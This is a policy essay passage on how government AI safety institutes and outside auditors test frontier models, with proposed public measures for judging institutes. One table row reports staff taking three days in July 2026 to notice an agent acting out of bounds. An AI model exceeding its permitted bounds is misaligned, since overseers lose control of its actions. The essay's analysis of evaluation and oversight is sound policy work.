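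According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an internal advisory group may review the company's safety decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. The company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own standards. This shows that a developer can choose to hold back a model, but also that it sets the standards the model has to meet.

OpenAI and Anthropic have objected that the British and American institutes test models differently, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. Some people conclude from this that the tests can't show whether a model is safe. The joint exercise partly supports this view, since small differences in settings and marking changed the results. But identical tests wouldn't justify certifying a model as safe either, because both institutes would miss the same problems.

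The institutes reply that they rely on companies' cooperation for early access and developers' expertise, and that companies might cooperate only as much as the law requires if a test could lead to a ban. This is a good argument against turning AISI into a licensing body, which would have to defend each refusal in court and might therefore test more cautiously. It is weaker against giving the power to impose bans to a separate regulator that could use AISI's findings, although companies would probably still become more guarded.

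Keeping the details of a flaw private doesn't excuse vague public statements about testing. With each release, an institute could publish a page stating which version it tested, for how long and for which risks, and whether any serious flaw remained unfixed at launch, without describing the flaw. A company that refused to allow such a page would be seeking credit for a government test while withholding the government's assessment, and the institute should then ask the company not to mention the test.

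### What outside auditors would change

The White House Accord of September 2026 may also reassure American companies. The six companies that signed it have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, Reuters reported. Scott Kupor, the vice chair of President Trump's task force on AI, suggested in October that auditors could report to company boards while the government keeps the ability to check and enforce compliance. He said in an interview that MeriTalk covered, "We're not just going to sit around" and wait for companies' own reports.

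An auditor that works for a company all year could examine its security, staffing and training methods, something a government tester with a few weeks' access can rarely do. But the company pays the auditor and can replace it, as in financial auditing, and a report to the board may never reach the public.

If the arrangement lasts, government institutes could run fewer routine tests and spend more time checking auditors' work. They could set the minimum method for audits, keep private tests that no auditor has seen, and repeat a random sample of audits. They could also plant faults in a model and count how many each auditor finds. The US centre has the expertise for this, but it would need a clear mandate and continued access to the models. Institutes would still need to do some testing themselves, because without it they would soon lose the ability to judge audits.

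The danger for AISI is that companies come to see a private audit as enough. An audit made for an American board wouldn't necessarily cover British concerns, and AISI has no right to read it.

### How to judge an institute

Institutes measure models much more carefully than anyone measures institutes. The table suggests some tests for them.

| Measure | Figure on record | Can outsiders calculate it? |
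|---|---|---|
| Days from a model's release to a published assessment | 7 for Kimi K3; 22 for the US report on GLM-5.2 | Yes |
| Published assessments of named models | 4 of AISI's 41 posts from January to 26 October 2026 name the tested model in the title | Yes |
| Forecasts that proved right | AISI wrongly expected no 2026 model to solve Zero Energy | Partly, if the institute publishes its forecasts |
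| Share of leading models tested before release | More than 30 models by the end of 2025, with no total to compare | Partly, because governments don't confirm every test |
| Agreement between institutes testing the same model | Broad agreement on GLM-5.2 | Partly, when both publish |
| Time before staff notice an agent out of bounds | Three days in July 2026 | Only after a published incident |
| Share of reported flaws that developers fix, and how fast | One business day for ChatGPT Agent | No, unless the developer reveals it |
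| Share of existing flaws that the institute finds | None | No |

Most of the measures that outsiders can calculate are the less important ones. An institute judged on its number of reports could publish many short ones about weak models. The low share of model assessments among AISI's 41 posts shows how little of the testing the public can see. It isn't a failure in itself, because the posts come from AISI's own list, which also includes grants, partnerships and software.

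For closed models, the most important measure is the share of flaws that developers fix. AISI could publish this share once a year as a few totals, without describing any flaw or naming a company. For open-weight models, the speed of warnings is a better measure, because a warning is much more useful before the weights are released.

It is harder to tell whether this work makes the public safer, because nobody can count the attacks that didn't happen, and companies might have made the same repairs without an institute. A contractor's report for NIST sketches a way to evaluate whether AI standards achieve goals such as reducing harm and increasing public trust.

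Outside auditors could help with the last measure in the table. Suppose an institute finds 20 serious flaws in a model, an auditor working separately finds 15, and 10 flaws are on both lists. The institute found 10 of the auditor's 15, so a reasonable guess is that it found two-thirds of all the serious flaws, which would make the total about 30. Biologists estimate animal populations this way. The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, but both teams will tend to find the obvious ones, so the true total is probably higher and the institute's share lower. The institute and the auditor would have to compare their lists, which the companies could agree to when they hire their auditors.
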